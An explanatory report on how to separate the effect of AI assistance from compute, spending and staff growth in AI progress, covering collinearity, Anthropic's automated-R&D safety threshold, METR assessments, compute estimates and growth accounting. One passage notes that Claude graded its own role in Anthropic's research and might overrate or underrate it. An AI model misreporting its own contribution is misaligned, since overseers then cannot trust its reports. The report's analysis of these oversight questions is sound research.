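# Separating the effect of AI assistance from compute, investment and staff growth in AI progress

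## The question and the inputs that grew together

AI companies now use their own AI systems to build newer ones. This AI assistance includes writing code, running experiments and proposing research ideas. The resulting models are improving faster than models did a few years ago, but over the same period the companies also bought much more computing power, spent much more money and hired more researchers. Any one of these changes could have sped up progress on its own. Measuring the effect of AI assistance therefore requires separating it from the effects of the other inputs that grew at the same time.

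Forecasts of AI progress depend on what caused past speed-ups. A speed-up from bigger budgets should fade once budgets grow more slowly, while one from AI assistance could reinforce itself, since better models give better assistance. At least one laboratory has also written this distinction into its safety policy.

### How a laboratory makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. Before training one, a laboratory spends months on research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that research into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. For example, a researcher might suspect that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. She assembles the data, writes the code, trains small models on the old and new mixes and compares their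 scores. The laboratory combines the ideas that pass such tests into a recipe, then uses far more computation to train the final model with it.

That last amount is the training compute. If the recipe stays fixed, more training compute produces a more capable model. Experiment compute, which some sources call R&D compute, is the computation the laboratory uses to test ideas beforehand. It excludes the final training runs and the computation that serves paying customers. Research staff supply the ideas, the code and the judgement about what to try next. Staff and experiment compute together produce algorithmic progress, which means improvements in methods and data that give the same capability for less training compute.

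AI assistance mostly helps with work that staff do, and it has spread unevenly across that work. Chan and colleagues point to large gains in writing and debugging code, and to an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. They found little data on how well AI systems monitor large training runs. The kind of help has also changed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* dates the use of chatbots for short snippets of code to 2023–2025 and the use of coding agents, which write and edit whole files, to 2025–2026. The company's current agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

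Capital spending differs from the other inputs because it works by buying them. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. An analyst who includes both those dollars and the chips they pay for in one calculation counts the same input twice. Dollars are also a poor measure of chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, at prices well above those of its multi-year contracts, so part of that money bought no extra computation. If an analyst has measured compute and staff directly, spending is useful mainly for checking those measurements.

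### Measuring progress

Researchers who write about the pace of AI use two main yardsticks. One is effective compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes it as the product of training compute and the "compute multipliers" that researchers discover:

effective compute = training compute × gain from algorithmic progress

A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress would mean. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

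In this example, if training compute keeps tripling each year, algorithmic progress has to supply the rest of the 81, a factor of 27. That is 3 × 3 × 3, or three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. AI assistance that doubles overall progress through better methods must therefore roughly triple the pace at which those methods improve; Cotra puts the figure at about 2.5 to 3. Researchers would have to speed up by more than that, because their labour is only one of the inputs to better methods.

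The other measure is based on benchmark results. Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The original GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126, and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) about 162. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. Steady progress on this scale means gaining a fixed number of points each year, while steady progress in effective compute means multiplying it by a fixed factor each year. The two measures can give different answers about whether progress has sped up, because gaining a point near the top of the scale may take more or less effective compute than gaining one lower down.

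Acceleration is the present rate of progress divided by an earlier one. Epoch AI finds that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). Scores for non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year, which gives a ratio of about 2.3. We can't tell the cause from this ratio. The faster trend began with reasoning models, at a time when staff at Anthropic still used AI by pasting snippets from a chatbot.

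### What would have happened without AI help

Researchers want to know how fast models would have improved with the same chips and staff but no AI assistance. Acceleration instead compares the current pace with the earlier one. Suppose a laboratory's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 20, but would gain 14 with today's chips and staff and no AI help. Progress has accelerated by a factor of 2, with compute and hiring accounting for 4 of the 10 extra points and AI assistance for 6. Although AI assistance caused most of the increase, it makes progress only 20/14, or about 1.4, times as fast as it would otherwise be.

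How much of the progress is credited to each input also depends on which input is subtracted first. AI assistance may help a laboratory more when it has plenty of chips for experiments. If so, some of the gain comes from having both inputs together and can't be credited to either alone.

Assuming that a laboratory would have had the same chips without AI assistance is also a choice. Better models earn revenue, and Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that more revenue means more money for compute. Without the assistance, a laboratory might have had weaker products, lower sales and fewer chips. It might also have used its chips differently, since researchers who can write experiments faster have reason to run more of them. Holding compute at its actual level excludes these indirect effects from AI's share, while letting compute fall along with the assistance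 includes them. These are both legitimate questions, but they have different answers, and much apparent disagreement comes from mixing them.

### Why the record alone cannot divide the credit

No one can observe the same laboratory over the same year both with and without AI tools. The obvious substitute is a regression, the standard statistical method for estimating how much an outcome changes with each of several inputs. It can work only if the data could, even in principle, distinguish one cause's effect from another's, a condition statisticians call identification. The following example describes an invented laboratory whose data do not meet this condition.

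| Year | Compute (units) | Research staff | AI use (units) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 120 | 4 | 110 |
| 3 | 90 | 180 | 16 | 120 |
| 4 | 270 | 270 | 64 | 130 |

Every year compute triples, staff grows by half, AI use quadruples and the score rises by 10. Let *a* be the points that come from tripling compute, *b* the points from adding half as many staff again, and *c* the points from quadrupling AI use. Each step from one year to the next then gives the same equation:

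*a* + *b* + *c* = 10

Setting *a* to 10 and the others to zero fits the table perfectly, which would mean AI contributed nothing. Setting *c* to 10 and the others to zero fits just as well, and so does setting the three to 4, 2 and 4. A regression gives no basis for choosing among these, a problem statisticians call collinearity. Another fifty years of the same pattern wouldn't help, because each year would only repeat the same equation.

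A single year in which AI use did not grow along with the other inputs would be enough to isolate its effect. Suppose that in year 5 compute triples and staff grows by half as usual, but AI use stays at 64 and the score rises by only 7. Then *a* + *b* = 7, and *c* must be 3. Much of the research on the real question involves looking for such a break in the pattern or trying to estimate *c* in another way, for instance by timing researchers with and without AI tools.

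Real inputs do not grow perfectly in step, but small differences in their growth do little to separate their effects. Suppose that in one year AI use had grown 3.5-fold instead of fourfold, which is about 90 per cent of the usual increase on a logarithmic scale. The score would rise by about 9 points that year if AI use accounted for all the progress, and by 10 if it accounted for none. Telling the two apart would depend on a one-point difference in a single year, while Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence interval for Claude Fable 5 is more than six points wide, from 159.3 to 165.8.

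AI assistance is itself a product of earlier progress, which adds a second problem to collinearity. When models get better, for whatever reason, researchers use them more, so AI use and capability would rise together even if the assistance contributed nothing. Chan and colleagues also describe the reverse effect, in which AI systems find software improvements that lead to more capable AI systems. Because causation is possible in both directions, a correlation between AI use and progress is weak evidence about the size of either effect.

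The effects of AI assistance also arrive late. A model released in June depends on experiments that researchers ran in the preceding months with the help of older models. June's score therefore has to be compared with an earlier level of AI use, and nobody outside the laboratories knows how much earlier. The laboratories have trouble with the timing too. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of Anthropic's share prospectus. On October 26, 2026, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

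There are also very few laboratories to compare. In Epoch AI's data, thirteen reasoning models led the field between September 2024 and June 2026. Ten came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. All three companies build and use coding agents, so none can serve as a comparison without AI assistance. Including smaller laboratories widens the sample, but they differ from the leaders in compute, staff and many other ways.

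Better data from the companies would help somewhat. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track researcher headcount, how compute is divided among uses, and the capital share, meaning the share of research spending that goes to capital such as compute rather than to labour. They consider all three fairly straightforward to collect. Even complete records would not remove the collinearity, but they would show whether the inputs ever diverged enough to help separate their effects.

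### A safety threshold that turns on attribution

Anthropic has had to take a position on the question anyway. The 2025 version of its policy set a threshold at AI's ability to cause a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Under the more detailed test in version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated research met in either of two cases. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. The other is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and this case has two conditions.

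The first condition is that Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, in the sense of the 81-fold example. The doubling must hold against two baselines: the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. The expected rate is a counterfactual, so this condition already raises the problem of attribution, which the policy mentions only later.

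The second condition is that the doubling must plausibly be substantially due to the automation of research or engineering, rather than to factors such as more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity. The trend must also look likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues. This is much less demanding than estimating *c*, because Anthropic does not have to show how much of the doubling AI caused or rule out a large contribution from chips. That choice is defensible for a warning threshold, given how long a firm estimate might take, but it means that meeting the threshold is weak evidence about the size of AI's share.

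At this level, Anthropic's plans include doing ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development activity and using AI systems to search the logs for threats, systematically testing its models' alignment, and publishing risk reports with outside review. The company also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, including protection against malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, but it does not commit to following them on its own.

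Assessments of whether Anthropic had reached the threshold changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. In its August risk report, as Zinner recounts, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. It was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the 2025 speed-up, but it called its models a key factor in the continuation of the faster trend. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR judged it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

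On November 2 Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the definition. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 translated the fuller passage in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). Anthropic based the statement on internal estimates and on expectations for future models. It had not designated any current model as over the threshold and was still assessing the data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's recent pace at about double that of the year before. On November 6 Cotra concluded from that assessment that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

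Anthropic's second amendment followed on November 10. According to Zinner, the company now stated that it had determined that the threshold was met, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said explicitly that the decision was not based on observations of current models, and it removed the sentence saying that it had designated none of them. One day earlier, in the technical document for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covered a single model, while the amendment concerned where the company's research is heading.

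Neither of the two grounds Anthropic gave for its determination measures what AI assistance contributed. An overall rate of progress includes the effects of chips and hiring, and Zinner points out that the company did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. The policy does have a sound reason to allow expectations as grounds, because a company that waits for benchmark trends to confirm a speed-up will act after the research behind it is done. But IT之家 notes the sceptics' view that a prospectus is also a sales document, and that a claim to be close to self-improving AI may be good marketing.

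## Public figures on compute, spending and staff

Anthropic based its decision about the threshold on internal estimates that outsiders cannot check. METR saw much of the underlying data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Everyone else works from company filings, leaks, press reports and estimates built on them. An outsider can tell from these sources roughly how much compute the largest US laboratories have, but it is much harder to tell how much of it goes to experiments or how many people do the research.

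### Compute and spending at each laboratory

Laboratories use several makes of chip, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, a unit named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The estimates so far cover only US developers, which leaves out the leading Chinese laboratories.

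Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's chips from the company's published electrical power capacity, which rose from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to an estimated 1.9 a year later. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, after a delay for installation (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). It then divides the added power by what each type of chip draws to get the number of chips. The estimate is 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Compute grew about 4.5-fold while power grew 3.2-fold, because newer chips do more work per watt.

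Epoch AI made a second estimate from rental prices and press reports of OpenAI's cloud spending. It gives 506,000 for the end of 2024, about a third higher than the first estimate, and 1.64 million for the end of 2025, close to the first estimate. OpenAI's compute therefore grew 4.5-fold during 2025 by the first, power-based estimate and 3.2-fold by the second. Epoch AI prefers the power-based figures, which come straight from the company and need fewer assumptions.

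Epoch AI had to rely on a competitor's figure for Anthropic's capacity. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet press reports put Anthropic's cloud spending for the year at only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or if the Amazon and Google chips it rents are much cheaper. An Amazon campus in Indiana also provides some physical evidence for a large capacity figure. Epoch AI estimates that the campus, which Anthropic probably has largely to itself, held about 700,000 of Amazon's chips by the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s.

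The estimate for Google DeepMind involves more guesswork. Epoch AI starts from about 5 million H100-equivalents owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company, and assumes that 69 per cent of them were running at the end of 2025. It assigns 46 per cent of the running chips to DeepMind, with a range from 32 to 67 per cent. For 2024, it calls its assumption about DeepMind's share "a fairly unprincipled guess". Meta is similarly hard to estimate because the systems that recommend posts and advertisements use much of its compute.

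Spending figures are more recent. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reported that Anthropic's compute bill was $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. In the table below, compute is in H100-equivalents, with Epoch AI's 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

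| Laboratory | Input | Figure and date | Source | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Power capacity | 0.2 GW (end of 2023); 0.6 GW (end of 2024); 1.9 GW (end of 2025) | Epoch AI | Company statement |
| OpenAI | Compute | 384,000 (276,000–485,000), end of 2024; 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million), end of 2025 | Epoch AI | Outside estimate from company statement |
| OpenAI | Cloud spending | $6.8 billion (2024); $16.3 billion (2025) | Epoch AI | Press reports |
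| OpenAI | Research and development expenses | $19 billion, about $8 billion of it compute (2025) | Epoch AI | Reported figure; compute part approximate |
| Anthropic | Compute | 209,000 (145,000–298,000), end of 2024; 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million), end of 2025 | Epoch AI | Outside estimate from press reports (2024) and a leaked memo (2025) |
| Anthropic | Cloud spending | $2.5 billion (2024); $6.8 billion (2025) | Epoch AI | Press reports |
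| Anthropic | Compute costs | $8.9 billion (first half of 2026) | Downing | Company filing |
| Anthropic | Compute and infrastructure costs | Nearly $10 billion (third quarter of 2026) | You | Company filing |
| Google DeepMind | Compute | 420,000 (214,000–775,000), end of 2024; 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million), end of 2025 | Epoch AI | Outside estimate, partly guesswork |
| Alphabet | "Alphabet-level activities" | $9.2 billion (2023); $10.5 billion (2024); $16.8 billion (2025) | Epoch AI | Audited accounts |
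| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Compute | 996,000 (606,000–1.64 million), end of 2025 | Epoch AI | Outside estimate, partly guesswork |

The audited figures in the table are also the least specific. Alphabet describes "Alphabet-level activities" as mainly shared AI research, but the category also includes philanthropy, human resources and legal costs. Anthropic's 2026 figures come from its share prospectus. A company is legally liable for errors in a prospectus, but figures for part of a year are normally unaudited, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual warning that its contents are incomplete and may change.

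The error from using spending to measure compute depends on how the price of compute changes. Todd notes that this price fell by around 30 per cent a year for years, then rose by 30 per cent in four months in early 2026. A laboratory that quadruples its spending gets 5.7 times as much compute if prices fall by 30 per cent, but 3.1 times as much if they rise by 30 per cent.

Anthropic's costs rose by a factor of 2.2, from an average of about $4.5 billion a quarter in the first half of 2026 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. About half of the third-quarter total went on the expensive short-term contracts described earlier. If the chips under those contracts cost twice the normal rate, Anthropic got only as much compute as $7.5 billion would have bought at normal rates, so its compute grew by a factor of 1.7 rather than 2.2.

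### National totals and the quality adjustment

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate the same inputs for the United States as a whole. They start from projections of the electricity that AI data centres use, convert it into hours of chip time, and multiply by hourly rental rates. Their "spending" is therefore an imputed rental value, which would differ from what companies actually paid. They also hold the rate for each type of chip constant, so a price rise like the one in early 2026 would not show up.

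By this method, spending on AI compute rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, growth of more than 140 per cent each year. Raw compute capacity more than tripled each year, from 1.1 million to 3.4 million to 10.7 million H100-equivalents. Capacity grew faster than spending because newer chips give more computation per dollar. H100-equivalents probably understate the improvement in chips, since they count operations and exclude gains in memory and in the connections between chips.

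Korinek and McKelvey's third figure, growth of more than 2000 per cent a year, is for quality-adjusted output. The adjustment reflects that a dollar spent on AI bought far more in 2025 than in 2023, just as a modern computer is worth more than an old one at the same price. They adjust separately for the two uses of compute.

For inference, which means running finished models for users, they use prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. They sort models into tiers by benchmark performance and record the lowest price in each tier every week. Measured within tiers, the price of a given level of performance fell by about 97 per cent a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as much text. But models' answers also grew longer by a factor of 2.2 a year, so the same job took more text. Dividing 35 by 2.2 leaves about 16 times as much work per dollar. Spending on inference grew about 2.4-fold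 a year, so output grew roughly 39-fold.

For research and training, they use an estimate published in 2024 that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls by two-thirds a year. Each unit of physical compute therefore does the work of three units from the year before. Physical compute also roughly tripled, so combined growth is about ninefold. They weight the two parts by their share of spending, which they assume to be equal. The average of 39 and 9 is 24, or growth of about 2300 per cent, in line with their published result.

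This adjusted series is useful for estimating how much AI the economy produces, but an analyst should not use it as an input when dividing the credit for progress. It already includes algorithmic progress, some of which AI assistance may have caused, so subtracting the series from the total would remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. Its research half also could not reveal a recent speed-up in algorithmic progress, because it uses the same threefold rate every year.

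The raw capacity series avoids both problems, but it covers more than the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading US laboratories together probably used less than half. Their compute was also growing faster than the total. Applying the national series to OpenAI would imply that its compute roughly tripled in 2025, whereas Epoch AI's preferred estimate is that it grew 4.5-fold.

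### What Anthropic measures about its own research

At least one public measurement of AI use inside a laboratory has been available since September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee its agents, and how the company allocates compute. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude, Anthropic's model, "leads" 26 per cent of the research and development work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), that figure is for August 2026, up from below 1 per cent in February. Claude at least collaborated with staff in more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

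Anthropic built the index from a sample of about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents dated July 2026. It sorted the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI systems carried out the work in each category. A separate Claude model graded the degree of automation on a six-level scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

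A rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is much faster than any plausible growth in chips or staff, so it could help to separate the effect of AI from theirs. But the index counts tasks that have passed a threshold. If Claude was already close to leading many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have produced this rise by August, with a much smaller change in the speed of research. Claude also graded its own maker's use of Claude, and a model might consistently overrate or underrate its own role. Even a perfectly accurate index would only measure the share of work that AI leads. A laboratory could hand over a quarter of its tasks and still be limited by how fast it can do the rest.

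Anthropic measured how much compute went to AI research and development and how much to safety research in the week of July 13–20, 2026. It cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so its share of compute does not reflect the whole effort. One week is also a short sample, because a laboratory in the middle of a large training run would divide its chips very differently a month later.

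The prospectus covers a longer period. Downing reported that most of the $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and that Anthropic estimated that less than a third, or under $3 billion, went to serving customers.

Anthropic designed these measurements to help outsiders monitor an agreement between laboratories to slow down, rather than to isolate the effect of AI assistance. Its chief executive had just called for such coordination. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data, which could let them track the same figures over time.

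The metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed in March 2026 come closer to making attribution possible, particularly the capital share of research spending. Public figures give a rough share of about 42 per cent for OpenAI in 2025, when about $8 billion of its $19 billion in research and development expenses went on compute. The rest presumably covers staff, data and other costs. If AI systems take over work from researchers, this share should rise, because the laboratory would be paying for chips instead of salaries. But it would also rise if investors gave the laboratory more money for chips, and it would fall if competition pushed up researchers' pay. These other influences illustrate why Chan and colleagues recommend reading their metrics in combination.

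Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments collect data on the capital share and the distribution of compute confidentially, possibly publishing only industry totals. This would protect trade secrets, but a total gives only one observation per period and hides differences between laboratories, so it would do little to reduce collinearity. Records of how researchers spend their time would be more informative but harder to collect. Chan and colleagues propose that outside groups build the time-tracking software.

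### Gaps between the figures and the inputs

Headcount is the clearest example of a public figure that can fail to measure the intended input. A laboratory's total staff includes people who sell products, support customers and handle legal work. Anthropic has had good reason to hire more of them because its first-half revenue rose from $1.1 billion to $16.3 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 compute plans are 'highly uncertain', analyst says*. Suppose a company grows from 1,000 people to 3,000 while its researchers increase from 500 to 900. Total staff has tripled, but research staff has grown by a factor of only 1.8. An analyst who used the total would greatly overestimate how much progress hiring could have produced.

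Pay is no better as a substitute for headcount. Epoch AI notes that Meta spent $15 billion in 2025 on a deal to bring in the chief executive of the data company Scale AI. In a series based on dollars, that one hire would look like thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues list researcher headcount among the metrics that outsiders could feasibly estimate from public sources, but anyone making the estimate would still have to decide whether to count the engineers who keep the experiments running.

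Money also comes months or years before the computation it pays for. Epoch AI assumes that a chip is first used between half a quarter and two quarters after it is sold, so it treats nearly a third of Alphabet's chips as idle at the end of 2025. Companies sign contracts even earlier. Meta signed a $14.2 billion deal with the cloud company CoreWeave in 2025, and Epoch AI infers that in early 2026 Meta was still paying at most about a third of the full yearly rate. Companies raise money earlier still. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion.

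An analyst who dates compute by when a laboratory paid for it will see spending that has no immediate effect on progress, followed some months later by progress that no new spending explains. If staff adopted better AI tools in the meantime, the tools will seem to have caused that progress.

Figures for total compute combine chips used to serve customers with chips used for research. OpenAI spent about half its compute budget on research and development in 2025, while Anthropic devoted most of its compute to research in early 2026. Korinek and McKelvey found so little data on the split that they assumed an even one for the whole country. The split can also change quickly. If a laboratory's total compute triples while the share for research falls from a half to a third, research compute only doubles.

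Companies differ in what compute and revenue they count as their own. When customers used Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic paid for the compute and booked all the revenue. Before 2026, when Microsoft ran OpenAI's models, OpenAI paid for none of the chips and received 20 per cent of the revenue. Epoch AI estimates that the choice of what to count can change a company's compute figure by 10 to 25 per cent.

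Research compute usually includes final training runs as well as experiments. It has to be divided further because only the experiments lead to better methods, but none of the figures in the table separates the two.

Laboratories often keep the training compute of individual models secret too. In 2024 Epoch AI found that the training compute of frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year, and could not rule out that the trend had sped up. Analysts sometimes have to infer the compute of newer models from prices. Todd observed that Anthropic's Mythos model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor and took this as some evidence that it was about five times larger. If so, an unusually large training run might explain an advance that others would credit to AI assistance. But the evidence is weak, because a high price may also reflect strong demand or a shortage of chips.

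### How measurement error shifts the credit

When the inputs grow together, random errors in the data for one of them systematically shift credit to the others, as well as making the results less precise. In the following example of four invented laboratories, each unit of added compute raises a laboratory's score by exactly one point, and AI assistance contributes nothing.

| Laboratory | AI use | True compute added | Measured compute added | Points gained |
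|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Heavy | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| B | Heavy | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| C | Light | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| D | Light | 2 | 3 | 2 |

A regression on true compute and AI use correctly estimates that each unit of compute adds one point and AI adds nothing. The estimate changes if the analyst has only the measured compute figures, each of which is wrong by one unit. The regression estimates the effect of compute by comparing laboratories with the same level of AI use. A and B differ by 4 measured units and 2 points, which suggests half a point per unit. C and D have the same measured compute, so comparing them adds no information about its effect. The regression therefore estimates that each unit of compute adds half a point, which is half the true value.

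The regression wrongly attributes the missing half of compute's effect to AI assistance. The heavy users gained 7 points on average and the light users gained 3, a difference of 4 points. Their measured compute also differs by 4 units on average. At half a point per unit, compute explains only 2 of the 4 points, so the regression attributes the other 2 to AI use, even though AI use had no effect.

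For random errors that are unrelated to either input, the general rule is:

estimated effect of compute = true effect × *V* / (*V* + *E*)

Here *V* is the variance of compute growth that is unrelated to AI use, and *E* is the variance of the error. In the example both equal 1, so the estimate falls by half. If the analyst had left AI use out of the regression, *V* would be the total variance of compute growth, 5, and the estimate would fall by a sixth. The error shrinks the estimate more when AI use is included because the regression then removes the variation in compute that is shared with AI use, which is most of it, while all of the error remains.

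Real data may well be this bad. Epoch AI's central estimates imply that compute in 2025 grew 3.8-fold at Google DeepMind, 4.5-fold at OpenAI and 5.7-fold at Anthropic, a gap of about 0.6 of a doubling between the slowest and the fastest. The two methods of estimating OpenAI's growth give 3.2-fold and 4.5-fold, a difference of about 0.5 of a doubling. The uncertainty about one laboratory is therefore nearly as large as the spread between the three, which is a reason for caution about regressions that compare laboratories on such figures.

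If an analyst overstates a laboratory's compute by the same 20 per cent every year, the estimated growth rate is still correct. Errors in measuring AI use have the opposite effect from errors in measuring compute, because they shrink the estimated effect of AI assistance and attribute more of the progress to chips and staff. AI use is probably measured less accurately than compute, with public figures for Anthropic's index at only a couple of dates, so an analyst can't assume that the overall bias overstates AI's effect.

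## Growth accounting with a production function

Estimating the effect of each input by regression is hard when all the inputs rise together. Growth accounting avoids this problem by using weights that the analyst sets beforehand instead of estimating them from the same data. The analyst multiplies each input's growth by its weight and subtracts the total from the growth of output. This works even for one laboratory in one year, but errors in the weights lead to errors in the result.

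### The Solow residual

The economist Robert Solow set out the method in 1957 to study the growth of the US economy. With two inputs, it comes down to one line:

residual = growth of output − (weight of capital × growth of capital) − (weight of labour × growth of labour)

Suppose output grows by 4 per cent in a year, capital by 6 per cent and labour by 1 per cent, with weights of 0.3 on capital and 0.7 on labour. Capital accounts for 1.8 percentage points of the growth and labour for 0.7, which leaves 1.5 points unexplained. This remainder is the Solow residual, also called total factor productivity. Sytsma (2025) notes in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* that economists generally regard it as the best proxy for technological progress.

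The weights are usually each input's share of total costs. In a competitive market, a firm that minimises its costs adds labour and capital until the last dollar spent on each produces the same extra output. If wages then make up 70 per cent of its costs, 1 per cent more labour raises output by about 0.7 per cent.

For an AI laboratory, the output is progress in capability and the inputs are chips and research staff. Counting only chips and staff leaves out AI assistance, so the effect of AI assistance ends up in the residual with everything else the analyst omitted or measured badly. When the scores of Anthropic's models jumped in early 2026, Todd considered explanations including more productive researchers, catching up with rivals and an unusually large training run. The residual would include the productivity gain and the catching up, as well as the effect of the training run if the analyst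 did not know how large the run was.

A residual can easily mislead, as an example from before coding agents shows. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) applied the method to decades of AI research. They gave labour a weight of 0.80, based on the share of output that US research organisations spend on payroll, and compute the remaining 0.20. Computing power doubled about every two years, so at that weight it should double research output every ten years. AI papers and patents did grow at about that rate over the long run, but scores on machine-learning benchmarks doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, far faster than the inputs could explain.

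AI assistance can hardly have caused that gap, since most of the data come from years when AI systems could not write useful code. One explanation Douglas and Verstyuk give is that they mismeasured compute. They assumed that AI research used a constant fraction of US computing power, but Nvidia's revenue rose from 3 per cent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022. Compute for AI probably grew much faster than their series, and the residual included the growth that the series missed. An analyst who found a similar gap today might well attribute it to coding agents, even if mismeasured compute had caused it.

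The residual can also leave out part of the effect of AI assistance. Coding agents run on chips, so if an analyst counts those chips as research compute, some of the agents' contribution is attributed to compute. Sytsma describes the same problem in national statistics, where AI's gains may appear as better capital, more skilled labour or total factor productivity. Sytsma found that capital's contribution to US labour productivity growth rose from about 0.3 percentage points a year in the 2010s to about 0.9 since 2023, while total factor productivity improved only modestly. The residual is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the effect of AI.

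### A model that includes AI assistance

To separate AI assistance from the residual, an analyst has to specify how it contributes to research. Analysts usually do this with a production function, a formula that calculates output from the amount of each input. Models of AI progress use two, one for capability and one for better methods.

For capability, the formula is the earlier definition of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. Because the two are multiplied, their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale, and overall progress is the growth of training compute plus the growth of algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training compute needed to match the language model GPT-2 on its basic training task, a simple measure of algorithmic efficiency,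 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

For better methods, they start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a version that can be written like this, where ^ means "to the power of":

growth rate of efficiency = constant × (research effort)^λ × (efficiency already reached)^−β

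The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, so that doubling the effort less than doubles the results. The exponent β represents how ideas become harder to find. If β is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder, and a laboratory has to keep increasing its research effort to maintain a steady rate of progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that this is the normal pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

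Research effort itself combines labour and experiment compute. The simplest way to combine them is the Cobb-Douglas function, named after the two men who introduced it in the 1920s:

research effort = labour^*a* × compute^(1 − *a*)

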